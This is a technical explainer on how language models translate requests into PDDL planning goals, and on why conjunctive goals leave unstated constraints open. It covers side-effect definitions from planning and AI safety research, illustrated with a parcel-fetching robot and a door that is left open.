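# Unstated constraints and side effects in PDDL goals written by language models

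## PDDL, planners and the translation of requests into goals

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Programs called planners search for these sequences, and people have used them for robots, deliveries, elevators and video game testing. Most planners read problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which a committee led by the computer scientist Drew McDermott created for a planning competition in 1998. Because PDDL takes some training to write, researchers have in recent years had large language models write it. A person makes a request in ordinary words, a model translates the request into a formal goal, and a planner looks for actions that reach the goal.

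A PDDL goal is usually a list of facts that must hold when the plan ends. The person making the request often wants more than the list contains. For example, someone who sends a robot to fetch a parcel may expect it to leave the doors as it found them, but not think to say so. Such an expectation is an unstated constraint. A side effect is any change that the plan causes and the goal does not list, whether or not anyone minds it. A plan can violate an unstated constraint and still count as correct because of how planners represent the world and interpret goals.

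### States and actions

A small example world has a robot, a parcel, and a hall and storeroom joined by a door. A planner's model of it consists of fluents, which are facts that actions can make true or false. Seven are enough here: `robot-in-hall`, `robot-in-store`, `parcel-in-hall`, `parcel-in-store`, `holding-parcel`, `hand-empty` and `door-open`. A state is the set of fluents that are true at one moment, and every fluent outside the set counts as false. At the start, the set contains `robot-in-hall`, `parcel-in-store` and `hand-empty`. The door is shut because `door-open` is not in the set.

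An action has preconditions that must be true before it can happen, a list of facts it adds to the state, and a list of facts it deletes.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| open-door | none | door-open | nothing |
| close-door | door-open | nothing | door-open |
| move-to-store | robot-in-hall, door-open | robot-in-store | robot-in-hall |
| move-to-hall | robot-in-store, door-open | robot-in-hall | robot-in-store |
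| pick-up (storeroom) | robot-in-store, parcel-in-store, hand-empty | holding-parcel | parcel-in-store, hand-empty |
| pick-up (hall) | robot-in-hall, parcel-in-hall, hand-empty | holding-parcel | parcel-in-hall, hand-empty |
| put-down (storeroom) | robot-in-store, holding-parcel | parcel-in-store, hand-empty | holding-parcel |
| put-down (hall) | robot-in-hall, holding-parcel | parcel-in-hall, hand-empty | holding-parcel |

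The robot can open and shut the door from either side, whether or not its gripper holds the parcel, and a parcel in the gripper counts as being in neither room. Seven fluents allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations of true and false values, but only 12 can be reached from this initial state, because the robot is in one of two rooms, the parcel is in either room or in the gripper, and the door is open or shut.

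Planning problems of this plain kind go by the name STRIPS, after a program that the Stanford Research Institute built around 1970 for its robot research. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, write such a problem as a tuple ⟨F, I, A, G⟩. F is the finite set of fluents, I ⊆ F is the initial state, A is the finite set of actions, and G ⊆ F is the goal. An action a can happen in a state s only if Pre(a) ⊆ s, that is, only if all its preconditions are in the state. It then produces the new state

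δ(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a).

An action changes the current state by first deleting the facts on its delete list and then adding the facts on its add list. All other facts stay the same. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) adds first and deletes afterwards, which makes a difference only when an action has the same fact on both lists. When the robot moves to the storeroom, the action deletes `robot-in-hall` and adds `robot-in-store`. The parcel stays where it was and the door stays open, because neither fact is on the action's lists.

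### The persistence of unmentioned facts

The logic-based problem solvers that came before STRIPS needed explicit rules for what an action leaves unchanged. A program had to prove everything it relied on, including the fact that boxes do not move when a robot does, and each such non-effect needed its own axiom. A domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these axioms, since most actions leave most properties alone (*The Frame Problem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, replaced the axioms with a convention. They named only the relations that an action affects and chose "to assume that the unnamed relations remain valid". The original PDDL manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), kept this convention, under which a predicate keeps its truth value if an action's effects do not mention it.

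Persistence means that a door does not open by itself while the robot is busy elsewhere. It gives a planner no reason to avoid opening the door or to shut it again, because planners have no built-in preference for leaving things alone. Ghallab and colleagues wanted PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning what actions are possible and what they do, and persistence is part of that physics. If someone wants the door to end up shut, that has to be stated in G, the only place in a STRIPS problem for requirements on the outcome.

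The rule does make side effects easier to trace. Classical planning, the basic form of planning that STRIPS problems belong to, also assumes that nothing happens except the planned actions, which rules out changes caused by other people or the weather. Under these two assumptions, every difference between the first state and the last, including any side effect, can be traced to some action in the plan.

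### Plans and goals

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the action is applied and the final state contains every fact in G. The set of acceptable final states is {s : G ⊆ s}, so a final state may include or lack any fluent outside G.

A problem usually has many valid plans. Some planners accept the first one they find, which is called satisficing planning. Others look for an optimal plan, the one with the fewest actions or, where actions have costs, the lowest total cost. Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, extended the language so that a modeller can specify a metric to minimise, such as energy use. "Optimal" then means best by that metric, so an optimal plan can still be untidy in any respect the metric omits.

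PDDL splits a problem into two files. The domain file holds the predicates and the actions, and one domain file can serve any number of tasks. The problem file holds the objects, the initial state and the goal of one task. Here is part of the domain file for the robot:

```
(define (domain parcel-world)
  (:predicates (robot-in-hall) (robot-in-store)
               (parcel-in-hall) (parcel-in-store)
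               (holding-parcel) (hand-empty) (door-open))
  (:action move-to-store
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (and (robot-in-hall) (door-open))
    :effect (and (robot-in-store) (not (robot-in-hall))))
  ...)
```

PDDL has no separate delete list; a `not` in the effect does that job. Now suppose that a user tells the robot: "Bring the parcel from the storeroom to the hall." A language model acts as the translator and writes the goal, and the problem file comes out like this:

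```
(define (problem fetch-parcel)
  (:domain parcel-world)
  (:init (robot-in-hall) (parcel-in-store) (hand-empty))
  (:goal (and (parcel-in-hall))))
```

The `and` here contains only one fact, which is valid PDDL. A goal written as a list of facts under an `and` is called a conjunctive goal.

`door-open` appears in neither the `:init` nor the `:goal` line. A fact missing from the initial state is false, but a fact missing from the goal may be either true or false when the plan ends. A reader who applies the first rule to the goal will wrongly think that the door has to end up shut.

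The 1998 manual already has an example in which the goal's writer dealt with this problem. A person has a dictionary at home and a briefcase with a paycheck inside it, and wants the dictionary and the briefcase at the office but the paycheck at home. Moving the briefcase moves everything in it, so the goal states that the briefcase and the dictionary are at the office and that the paycheck is at home. The paycheck is at home from the start, but the person writing the PDDL included that fact because they knew what the owner wanted and saw that moving the briefcase could conflict with it.

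Full PDDL also allows goals with "or", "not" and "for all", along with more exotic features. However, *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, an early guide to the language, notes that most planners support only the STRIPS subset or a small extension of it.

### Two ways to use a translator

In the more modest set-up, the language model writes only the goal. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 a PDDL domain, some worked examples and an English instruction, and asked for the goal alone. They reasoned that models of the time translated well but planned badly. They also saw that requests leave things out. "Make a tomato sandwich" does not mention that the tomato should be sliced or that it belongs between two pieces of bread, so the translator has to supply both details. Both concern the sandwich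 the user asked for. An unstated wish about the kitchen door would be a different sort of gap, because the translator could not fill it from knowledge about sandwiches.

*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) describes a recent version of the same set-up, from a company that uses planners to test video games. An expert writes the domain file once per game, and the initial state comes from the game itself. The model turns a tester's informal sentence into a `:goal` clause or explains why the domain cannot express it. Two features of the prompt matter for unstated constraints. It asks for simple goals with "as few expressions and predicates as necessary", an instruction added because earlier answers had been convoluted and often wrong. It also includes the domain, the list of objects and the request but leaves out the initial state,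 because long problem files had made the models less accurate.

Both choices are reasonable for game testing. For the robot, though, they would leave the translator without information about whether the door starts open or shut. It could not put "leave the door as it is" into a conjunctive goal without guessing, and the request for brevity would make it less likely to include that condition at all.

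In the more ambitious set-up, the model writes the whole problem file. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) made this approach well known. A human expert writes the domain file and supplies one example, a task description in English with its problem file. GPT-4 takes this example and a description of a new task, and writes the new task's objects, initial state and goal. A classical planner, Fast Downward, then searches for a plan, which GPT-4 translates into English or a robot carries out. The example proved essential. In one blocks problem without it, GPT-4 used a predicate that the domain did not define and omitted the fact that one of the blocks stood on the table.

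Liu and colleagues tried the system on a real home robot with one gripper. The user wanted a mustard bottle taken from the coffee table to the pantry and an empty soup can from the side table thrown away. GPT-4 wrote a goal of two facts:

```
(:goal (and (at mustard-bottle pantry) (at soup-can recycle-bin)))
```

It also wrote a metric for minimising total cost, which depended on the distances between places. The planner's solution was to carry the bottle as far as the side table, set it down, throw away the can, pick the bottle up again and go on to the pantry. That plan had a cost of 22. When GPT-4 planned by itself, it made two trips at a cost of 31.

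### What the planner guarantees

In 2023 the main argument for having language models write PDDL instead of plans was that they could not plan. Liu and colleagues asked how far models could be used directly for planning and answered "Not at all". That answer is out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new tasks from eight competition domains, while the best classical planner solved 234.

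The remaining arguments for classical planners are that they need little computation and offer guarantees. The classical planners ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds. Many planners are also sound, meaning that every plan they return is valid, and complete, meaning that they find a plan if one exists and they have enough time. Language models have neither property, so Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with VAL, a program that tests validity, and discarded the invalid ones. Their models also received the goal already written in PDDL, so better planning by language models does not help determine whether a goal is the right one.

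All these guarantees depend on what the domain and problem files say. A sound planner's plan reaches the written goal, the one the planner receives, from the initial state in the problem file and under the action rules in the domain file. VAL checks the plan against the same files. The files include only those parts of the intended goal, everything the user wants to be true at the end, that somebody wrote into them.

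Some errors in the files are also easier to notice than others. Most of LLM+P's failures came from faulty problem files, for instance one that left out an initial fact, and somebody notices these because the planner finds no plan. A fact missing from the goal doesn't cause this kind of failure. Removing a fact from G leaves every previously valid plan valid, since a final state that contains the longer list of facts also contains the shorter one. The problem stays solvable and may get easier.

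Researchers who build these pipelines know that a file can be solvable and still be wrong. Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, surveyed nearly 80 works and concluded that it remains uncertain whether files that parse and have solutions match human goals. They add that current methods for writing problem files rely on users to spell out each predicate, which a user with an unstated wish has not done.

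Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, add a second language-model call after the parser, the planner and VAL. This critic compares the problem file with the English description and can send the file back for repair, for up to three attempts in all. It must tie every complaint to explicit evidence in the description, the domain or the generated file, and must report ambiguity rather than invent a mismatch. These rules should reduce false alarms, but they also limit what the critic can catch. In the parcel problem, it would find that the request and the goal both concern a parcel, and that the user's sentence doesn't mention a door.

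## What a conjunctive goal leaves open

A state s satisfies a goal G when G ⊆ s, whatever the values of the other fluents. In the lecture slides *Classical Planning Problems*, Kvarnström (2019) explains that a goal about a harbour requires containers 1 and 3 to end up in pile 2, and that "we don't care about any other facts".

An initial state must describe one exact situation, and a compact way to do that is to list the true facts and treat every unlisted fact as false. A goal describes a set of acceptable situations, so it leaves unlisted facts open. *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* notes that a goal has the same form as an action's precondition. Moving to the storeroom requires a robot in the hall and an open door, wherever the parcel is, and a goal likewise constrains only the facts it lists.

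If the rule for initial states also applied to the goal, the problem would have no plan. The goal `parcel-in-hall` would then describe a state in which that fact is true and the other six are false, so the robot would be in neither room and its gripper would be neither empty nor full. No sequence of actions reaches that state. To make the problem solvable under that rule, someone would have to write out the entire final state, including facts that the user never thought about. Partial goals avoid this work, and planning research assumes them. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), which examines how well language models detect a user's hidden intentions, still defines G as a partial specification in its formal set-up.

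### The parcel example solved

The goal fixes one of the seven fluents, so 2⁶ = 64 truth assignments satisfy it. Most are impossible, such as those with the parcel in both rooms at once. Four of the 12 reachable states satisfy the goal. In all four, the parcel is in the hall and the gripper is empty, but the robot may be in either room and the door may be open or shut.

| Robot at the end | Door at the end | Fewest actions |
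|---|---|---|
| hall | open | 5 |
| hall | shut | 6 |
| storeroom | open | 6 |
| storeroom | shut | 7 |

The shortest plan is:

```
open-door
move-to-store
pick-up (storeroom)
move-to-hall
put-down (hall)
```

No shorter plan exists, and no other plan has five actions. The robot has to open the door, enter the storeroom, pick up the parcel, return and put it down, because the parcel can only travel in the gripper and the robot cannot enter while the door is shut. The final state is {`robot-in-hall`, `parcel-in-hall`, `hand-empty`, `door-open`}, although the door was shut at the start. A sixth action, `close-door`, would shut it again, either at the end or just before the robot puts the parcel down. Both six-action plans are valid, but a planner that minimises the number of actions will not return either.

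The five-action plan returns the robot to the hall and empties its gripper again, although the goal requires neither. It does so only because the parcel has to end up in the hall. If the request had been to carry a parcel from the hall to the storeroom, the shortest plan would have left the robot in the storeroom.

The same thing happens in an example that Aiello and Georgievski use to teach the basic definitions. A person is at home behind a locked door, without the keys, and the goal is for the person to be outside with the keys. Two states satisfy this goal, one with the door locked and one with it open. The plan in their notes is to get the keys, unlock the door and go out, which is a correct solution but leaves the home unlocked.

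### Why optimal plans do not tidy up

The open door is not a peculiarity of the example. Let π be an optimal plan, and let every action have a positive cost. Suppose that someone could delete one or more actions from π and the remaining actions, in the same order, still formed a valid plan. The shorter plan would cost

c(π) − (total cost of the deleted actions) < c(π),

so π would not have been the cheapest plan after all. An optimal plan therefore contains no deletable action, and no deletable group of actions either.

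An action is deletable if it changes only fluents that are absent from the goal and from the preconditions of all later actions, because without it the later actions can still happen and the final state still contains every fact in G. No optimal plan contains such an action. Shutting the door after the robot's last trip is one example. Likewise, if the robot finishes by carrying a box back to where it found it, the pick-up, the move and the put-down are deletable together, unless the goal contains a fact that depends on them.

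In *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, Fink and Yang (1993) call a plan "perfectly justified" if no step or group of steps can be removed without making the plan fail. One of their examples is a plan for boiling water: fill a cup, empty it, fill it again, and put it in the microwave. Removing only the emptying step breaks the plan because a full cup cannot be filled, and removing only the second filling puts an empty cup in the microwave. Removing both steps leaves a plan that works. Fink and Yang call such steps "useless", and shutting the door is useless in the same sense if the goal doesn't mention the door.

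The assumption about costs matters. If the metric counts only the distance travelled, shutting a door is free, so the plans with and without `close-door` tie and an optimal planner may return either. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) gives each free action a cost of 1 and scales up all the other costs, in order to remove redundant actions even when they cost nothing. With those costs, an optimal plan again leaves the door open. The assumption holds automatically wherever "optimal" means "fewest actions", as it does in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*.

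The argument rules out pointless damage as well as pointless tidying. An optimal plan never includes a detour to open a second door that the robot doesn't need to use, because the detour could be deleted. The side effects of an optimal plan therefore all come from actions that the plan needs.

Planners that settle for any valid plan offer no such assurance. Salerno and colleagues illustrate this with four blocks on a table, A to D, and the goal of having B on top of A. Picking up B and stacking it on A is enough. An equally valid plan first picks up C and stacks it on D, which is unnecessary because the goal doesn't involve either block.

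Such plans are common. In *Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans using Classical Planning* (2023), the same researchers took 700 plans from planners built for speed and lowered the total action cost of 283 of them just by deleting actions. In the 2025 paper, on average about 4% of the actions were redundant in plans from LAMA and BFWS, 12% in those from Madagascar and almost 23% in those from YAHSP3.

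These redundant actions probably shut doors by luck only rarely. A `close-door` at the end of the parcel plan is what Salerno and colleagues call "trivially redundant", because its effects contribute neither to the goal nor to any later action that does. In their benchmark, only 0.7% of actions on average were trivially redundant. The other redundant actions had effects that later steps used, like stacking C on D, which frees the gripper for B. If a fast planner did happen to shut the door, a program that removes redundant actions would take that step out again. Salerno and colleagues point out that finding the optimal clean-up is NP-complete, but trivially redundant actions are the easy ones to find.

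### Forms of unstated constraint

The door is a case of omission. It differs from ambiguity, which would arise if there were two parcels and "the parcel" could mean either. It also differs from an effect that the model cannot represent, such as scratches on the floor in a domain with no fluent for scratches. Klassen and colleagues observe that hand-built domains often lack the symbols for many side effects.

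Unstated constraints take several forms, and adding facts to the goal works for only some of them. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* distinguishes achievement goals, which must be true in the final state, from maintenance goals, which must be true in every state on the way. A conjunctive PDDL goal contains only achievement goals.

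| Constraint | Example | Can extra facts in the goal express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged at the end | The door is shut afterwards, as it was before | Yes |
| Restored after use | The robot shuts the door behind it every time | Only for the last time |
| Never true on the way | The robot stays out of a room where people are meeting | No |
| Kept unless the task requires otherwise | The seal on the front entrance stays intact if there is another way in | Not with one fixed list |
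| Limit on a resource | The robot finishes with at least half its charge | Yes, if the domain tracks the charge |

Conditions on the end state are the easy case, but even requiring the door to be shut can be difficult. Plain STRIPS goals contain only positive facts, and the parcel domain has no fluent for "shut". Some planners accept `(not (door-open))` in a goal, but Kvarnström warns that support for negated facts can be buggy. The workaround is to define an opposite fluent, here `door-shut`, and have the actions keep it up to date. A translator that writes only goals cannot do this, because it requires editing the domain file, which is usually the expert's job.

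A condition on the end state also allows anything to happen before it. In the briefcase example from the 1998 manual, the goal includes the paycheck being at home at the end. A plan that took the paycheck to the office and brought it back would satisfy this condition, and only the extra actions would count against it.

This is why "restored after use" is a separate form. Suppose the storeroom is refrigerated and the user expects the robot to shut the door behind it each time. The plan then needs eight actions: open the door, go in, shut it, pick up the parcel, open the door, come out, shut it, put the parcel down. If "door shut" is added to the goal, this plan is valid, but so are the six-action plans. An optimal planner will choose a six-action plan, which leaves the door open the whole time the robot is inside.

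A goal cannot require that a condition never be true during a plan. If one route to the storeroom passes through a third room that must not be entered, and another goes round it, plans using the two routes can end in the same state. A goal tests only the final state, so every possible goal accepts both plans or rejects both, even if it includes more facts, "or", or "for all". Such a requirement needs a trajectory constraint, which is separate from the goal in PDDL.

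Users may also expect something to happen during the plan, such as the robot knocking before it enters. Poole and Mackworth call this a transient goal. A modeller could add a fluent `knocked` that no action deletes, and the translator could include it in the goal, but a plan in which the robot knocks only after coming back out would still satisfy that goal.

The sealed entrance raises another problem. Suppose that breaking the seal is irreversible. If the goal includes `seal-intact`, the planner uses the back entrance if there is one and otherwise finds no plan. If the goal omits it, the planner breaks the seal whenever the front entrance is quicker. The user wants the fact in the goal only if there is a back entrance. A translator could try the stricter goal first and drop the fact if no plan exists. With several such conditions, it might have to choose which to drop, and a plain list of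 facts doesn't show which matter more.

An earlier edition of the textbook, in *Initial States and Goals*, mentions resource goals such as minimising the energy used or the time travelled, which belong in the metric. A resource limit can go in the goal if the domain represents the remaining amount. Plain STRIPS has no numbers, so the modeller would need a separate fluent for each level of battery charge, for example.

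Modellers generally avoid enforcing these wishes through action preconditions, such as requiring the door to be shut before the parcel can be put down. Kvarnström gives the usual rule that preconditions should describe what an agent can do, not what it would be suitable to do. One of his examples of a suitability condition would let a crane lift a container only when the goal requires that container to move. This condition is close to an instruction to leave other things alone, and under the usual rule it does not belong in an ordinary domain file.

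### "Everything else as before"

Many unstated wishes about the end state seem to amount to one wish, that the planner do what was asked and leave everything else as it was. A conjunctive goal cannot express "as it was", because the planner checks the goal against the final state only and does not compare that state with the initial one. Somebody therefore has to copy the initial facts into the goal one by one. A translator that receives the domain and the request but not the initial state, as in the game-testing set-up of Balyo and colleagues, cannot do this. The list of facts can also get long. In a haulage problem described by Aiello and Georgievski, with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, moving one container and leaving the others in place would take 249 extra facts, not counting any for the trucks.

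Copying everything also goes wrong, because the task itself has to change some of it. The parcel problem starts with `robot-in-hall`, `parcel-in-store` and `hand-empty`. The goal does not list `parcel-in-store`, so on a literal reading that fact belongs to "everything else". But no reachable state has the parcel in both rooms, and a goal with both facts has no solution. Whoever writes the list must know that putting the parcel in the hall removes it from the storeroom. With that fact left out, the goal works:

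```
(:goal (and (parcel-in-hall) (robot-in-hall)
            (hand-empty) (not (door-open))))
```

Its shortest plans are the six-action ones that shut the door.

A different representation removes this clash. Kvarnström explains that many planners look for facts that can never be true together and merge them into one variable with several values. The parcel's position becomes a single variable with the values hall, storeroom and gripper. The goal sets that variable, so "everything else" means the other variables, which can all return to their initial values.

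Even so, the repair does not always work. In the blocks example from Salerno and colleagues, the top of A is clear at the start, and the goal does not mention whether it is clear at the end. "Everything else as before" would therefore require the top of A to be clear while B sits on it. A person sees this conflict at once. In a large domain, checking whether any plan satisfies the goal together with a given list of initial facts is itself a planning problem, and deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete even for classical planning.

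## What counts as a side effect, and which side effects are unwanted

The robot's five-action plan leaves the door open and moves the parcel out of the storeroom, and the goal lists neither change. Only the open door is likely to bother anyone, since the parcel has to leave the storeroom to reach the hall. Planning researchers have separate definitions for which changes count as side effects and which of those are unwanted.

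### Changed facts

For STRIPS problems, Klassen and colleagues give side effects an exact definition. Let π be a plan that solves ⟨F, I, A, G⟩, and let δ(I, π) be the state in which it ends. A fluent f is a fluent side effect of π if

f ∈ δ(I, π), f ∉ I and f ∉ G.

In words, f was false at the start, is true at the end and does not appear in the goal. The negation ¬f is a fluent side effect if

f ∈ I and f ∉ δ(I, π),

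which means that f was true and no longer is. This half of the definition does not need to mention the goal, because a STRIPS goal contains only positive facts and a valid plan leaves all of them true.

Here are the fluent side effects for the four reachable states that satisfy the parcel goal:

| Robot at the end | Door at the end | Fluent side effects | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall | open | `door-open`, ¬`parcel-in-store` | 2 |
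| hall | shut | ¬`parcel-in-store` | 1 |
| storeroom | open | `robot-in-store`, ¬`robot-in-hall`, `door-open`, ¬`parcel-in-store` | 4 |
| storeroom | shut | `robot-in-store`, ¬`robot-in-hall`, ¬`parcel-in-store` | 3 |

The five-action plan has two fluent side effects, the six-action plans have one, and no valid plan has none.

These numbers depend partly on how the modeller describes the world. A robot that stays in the storeroom adds two side effects only because two fluents record its position. Likewise, if a single variable recorded the parcel's position, its absence from the storeroom would not count as a separate change. Klassen and colleagues also point out that a plain count does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. A modeller could give a broken vase more weight than a moved chair, but someone would have to choose the weights for each domain.

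### Lost goals and lost routines

Klassen and colleagues propose a more general way to find harmful changes, by looking at how the plan affects other agents in the same environment. They assume that the acting agent first carries out its plan, and then some agent, possibly the same one, gets a turn. Their everyday example is a shared kitchen where roommates take turns cooking alone.

Each agent i has its own set of actions. A goal Ĝ is achievable by agent i in a state s if some sequence of i's actions leads from s to a state that contains Ĝ. The acting agent's plan π has a goal side effect on agent i with respect to Ĝ if

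Ĝ is achievable by i in I, but not in δ(I, π).

A policy side effect concerns a particular way of reaching the goal Ĝ. A partial policy ρ assigns an action to some or all states, like a routine a person follows without considering alternatives. The plan π has a policy side effect with respect to ρ and Ĝ if following ρ leads to Ĝ from I but not from δ(I, π).

A goal side effect always comes with policy side effects. If no sequence of an agent's actions reaches the goal any more, no policy that used to reach it still works. A policy side effect can occur without a goal side effect, because an agent whose routine breaks down may have another way to reach the same goal. The agent then has to replan, and it may not know that it needs to.

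The paper's example is a "Canadian wildlife domain", in which a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches. Animals cannot enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil cuts the animals off from all three destinations, so this plan has three goal side effects.

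The truck can also clean up to three cells. In one plan, it cleans cells so that the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain, though not by the raccoon's usual path. This plan has one goal side effect, because the beaver can no longer reach the wood, and two policy side effects, because the beaver's route to the wood and the raccoon's route to the fountain no longer work. Klassen and McIlraith's earlier version of the work, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, includes a plan that keeps both of the beaver's destinations reachable but not the fountain. That plan also has one goal side effect, but only one policy side effect. Keeping all three destinations reachable would require four clean cells.

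The two cleaning plans tie on goal side effects, so choosing between them on that basis means deciding whether the wood matters more than the fountain. Klassen and colleagues leave this to weights. Given a set H of pairs, each with a possible future goal Ĝ and an agent i, the score of a plan is

Σ w(Ĝ, i), summed over the pairs in H whose goal agent i can no longer reach.

With weights of 1, the score is the number of lost goals. The weight can also be the probability that agent i acts next and wants Ĝ, or a measure of how important the goal is. In either case, the score depends on which agents and goals someone put into H.

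Suppose the parcel problem has a second agent, a guard who sits at a desk elsewhere in the building and whose only action is to arm an alarm. This action works only when the storeroom door is shut. At the start the guard can arm the alarm. The five-action plan leaves the door open, and the guard cannot shut it from the desk, so the guard can no longer arm the alarm. The open door is now a goal side effect as well as a fluent side effect. The six-action plans avoid it.

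If the robot did exactly the same thing but the guard could also shut the door, the goal side effect would disappear, because the guard could still arm the alarm after shutting the door. If the guard's routine was only to press the button, there would be a policy side effect instead. If the routine already included checking the door and shutting it, there would be no policy side effect either.

A plan can have a goal side effect without any fluent side effect. If the user asks the robot to open the door, `door-open` is in the goal, so opening the door is not a fluent side effect. But the guard still cannot arm the alarm, which is a goal side effect.

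### The intended goal

None of these definitions mentions what the user wants. For that, *Do You Even Know What I Want?* uses a definition from Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*. They write Gᴴ for the goal that the human specifies and G* for the goal that the human really has, which contains Gᴴ and possibly more. Dᴿ is the robot's domain model, Iᴿ is its initial state, and T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) is the state to which a sequence of actions π leads. The goal Gᴴ is misaligned with G* if there is some π for which

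T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊇ Gᴴ but T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊉ G*.

When a language model writes the PDDL, Gᴴ corresponds to the written goal and G* to the intended goal. The written goal is misaligned if at least one plan satisfies it without satisfying the intended goal. Suppose the parcel domain has a fluent `door-shut` and the user wants the door shut afterwards. The intended goal is then {`parcel-in-hall`, `door-shut`}. The five-action plan achieves only `parcel-in-hall`, so the written goal {`parcel-in-hall`} is misaligned.

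Leaving a condition out of the goal does not always have this result. Suppose the user also wants the robot's gripper to be empty at the end. In this domain, the gripper is empty in every reachable state where the parcel is in the hall, so any plan that achieves the written goal also meets this condition, and the omission is harmless. The same omission could do harm in a domain with a second parcel, which the robot might still be holding at the end.

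A single bad plan is enough to make a goal misaligned, even if the planner would never return that plan. Suppose the user wants the robot back in the hall. An optimal planner would return the five-action plan, which leaves the robot there, but the written goal is still misaligned because a longer plan leaves the robot in the storeroom. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) uses a more lenient definition for reward functions, counting one as misspecified only if at least one optimal policy violates the user's expectations. By that standard, the open door would still be a problem, but the robot's position would not. The stricter test suits planners that may return any valid plan.

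Whether a change is a side effect depends on the written goal, and whether it is unwanted depends on the intended goal. If the translator adds `door-open` to the parcel goal, perhaps because the robot has to open the door anyway, the five-action plan is still the shortest. The open door is no longer a side effect, but it is still unwanted if the user wanted the door shut. If the written goal instead stays as it was and the user is about to push a trolley through the doorway, the open door is a side effect that the user welcomes.

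An outcome can also be unwanted when the plan has disturbed nothing. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a user who asks a household robot for tea, hoping it will use good leaves. The robot takes the nearest leaves, which are poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard. The fact "good leaves used" is false both before and after the plan, so no list of side effects would include the user's complaint.

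An unwanted side effect and an unfulfilled wish can occur together. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, a user asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent and expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees. The fees are the unwanted side effect, and the missing card payment is the unfulfilled wish.

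Many AI safety researchers combine both conditions in the term "negative side effect". *Epistemic Side Effects* (McIlraith, 2023) defines it as "undesirable changes to the world that are allowed by the explicit objective". *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) uses it for undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, and argues that such effects do not always show that the objective was wrong. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The objective was sensible, but the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds into moving. In PDDL terms, that is a fault in the domain file, which a better goal would not correct.

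Another possibility is to compare the outcome with what the user expected. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) defines goal state divergence as the set of fluents on which the expected and actual final states differ. In its example, the user expects a greenhouse robot to water some plants with a watering pail, but the robot sprays them with a hose, wets the heat lamps and starts a fire. If the parcel's owner expects to find the robot in the hall and the door shut, the divergence after the five-action plan is just {`door-open`}. The parcel's absence from the storeroom is not included, because the owner expected it.

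The user's expectation is usually hard to know exactly, so Sikes and colleagues also compute the smallest and largest divergence over all pairs of valid plans. For the parcel these are 0 and 3, if the user and the robot share a model. However, a user can expect an outcome without wanting it. An owner may picture the robot in the hall but not care if it stays in the storeroom.

### Necessary and welcome changes

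Klassen and McIlraith call a side effect necessary if it occurs in every plan for the goal, and discretionary otherwise. The parcel's absence from the storeroom is necessary. Leaving the door open at the end is discretionary, although opening it at some point is necessary. Every valid plan changes all six fluents outside the parcel goal at some stage, but only one of them has to be different at the end. Planning researchers call a condition that holds at some point in every valid plan a landmark. Planners already compute landmarks to guide their search, and the same computation can be used to identify changes that a task cannot be done without.

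Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) use the term more narrowly in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, where they describe the problem of side effects as one of avoiding unnecessary changes. On their usage, the parcel's absence from the storeroom would hardly count as a side effect. For the parcel, the difference is mostly one of wording, but calling only unnecessary changes side effects makes it easy to overlook a necessary change that somebody minds.

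The sealed entrance is an example. If there is no back entrance, breaking the seal is necessary, but the user may still object. Klassen and McIlraith suggest that an undesirable landmark might be a reason not to carry out the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that users sometimes accept an unwanted effect once they learn it is unavoidable, such as a car splashing through puddles when every road to the destination has them. They say there is no alignment problem in such a case.

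Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition does not capture this kind of acceptance well. If `seal-intact` is in G*, every plan that reaches the parcel violates G*, and the written goal counts as misaligned. If it is not, a plan that needlessly breaks the seal counts as fine. Like the written goal, G* is a fixed list of facts, so it has difficulty expressing conditional wishes.

Some side effects are welcome. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) write in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it", but they expect side effects to be harmful on average, because an environment may already reflect what people prefer and changes tend to disturb it. This presumption is reasonable for a closed storeroom door, which somebody probably shut on purpose, but much weaker for a spill on the floor.

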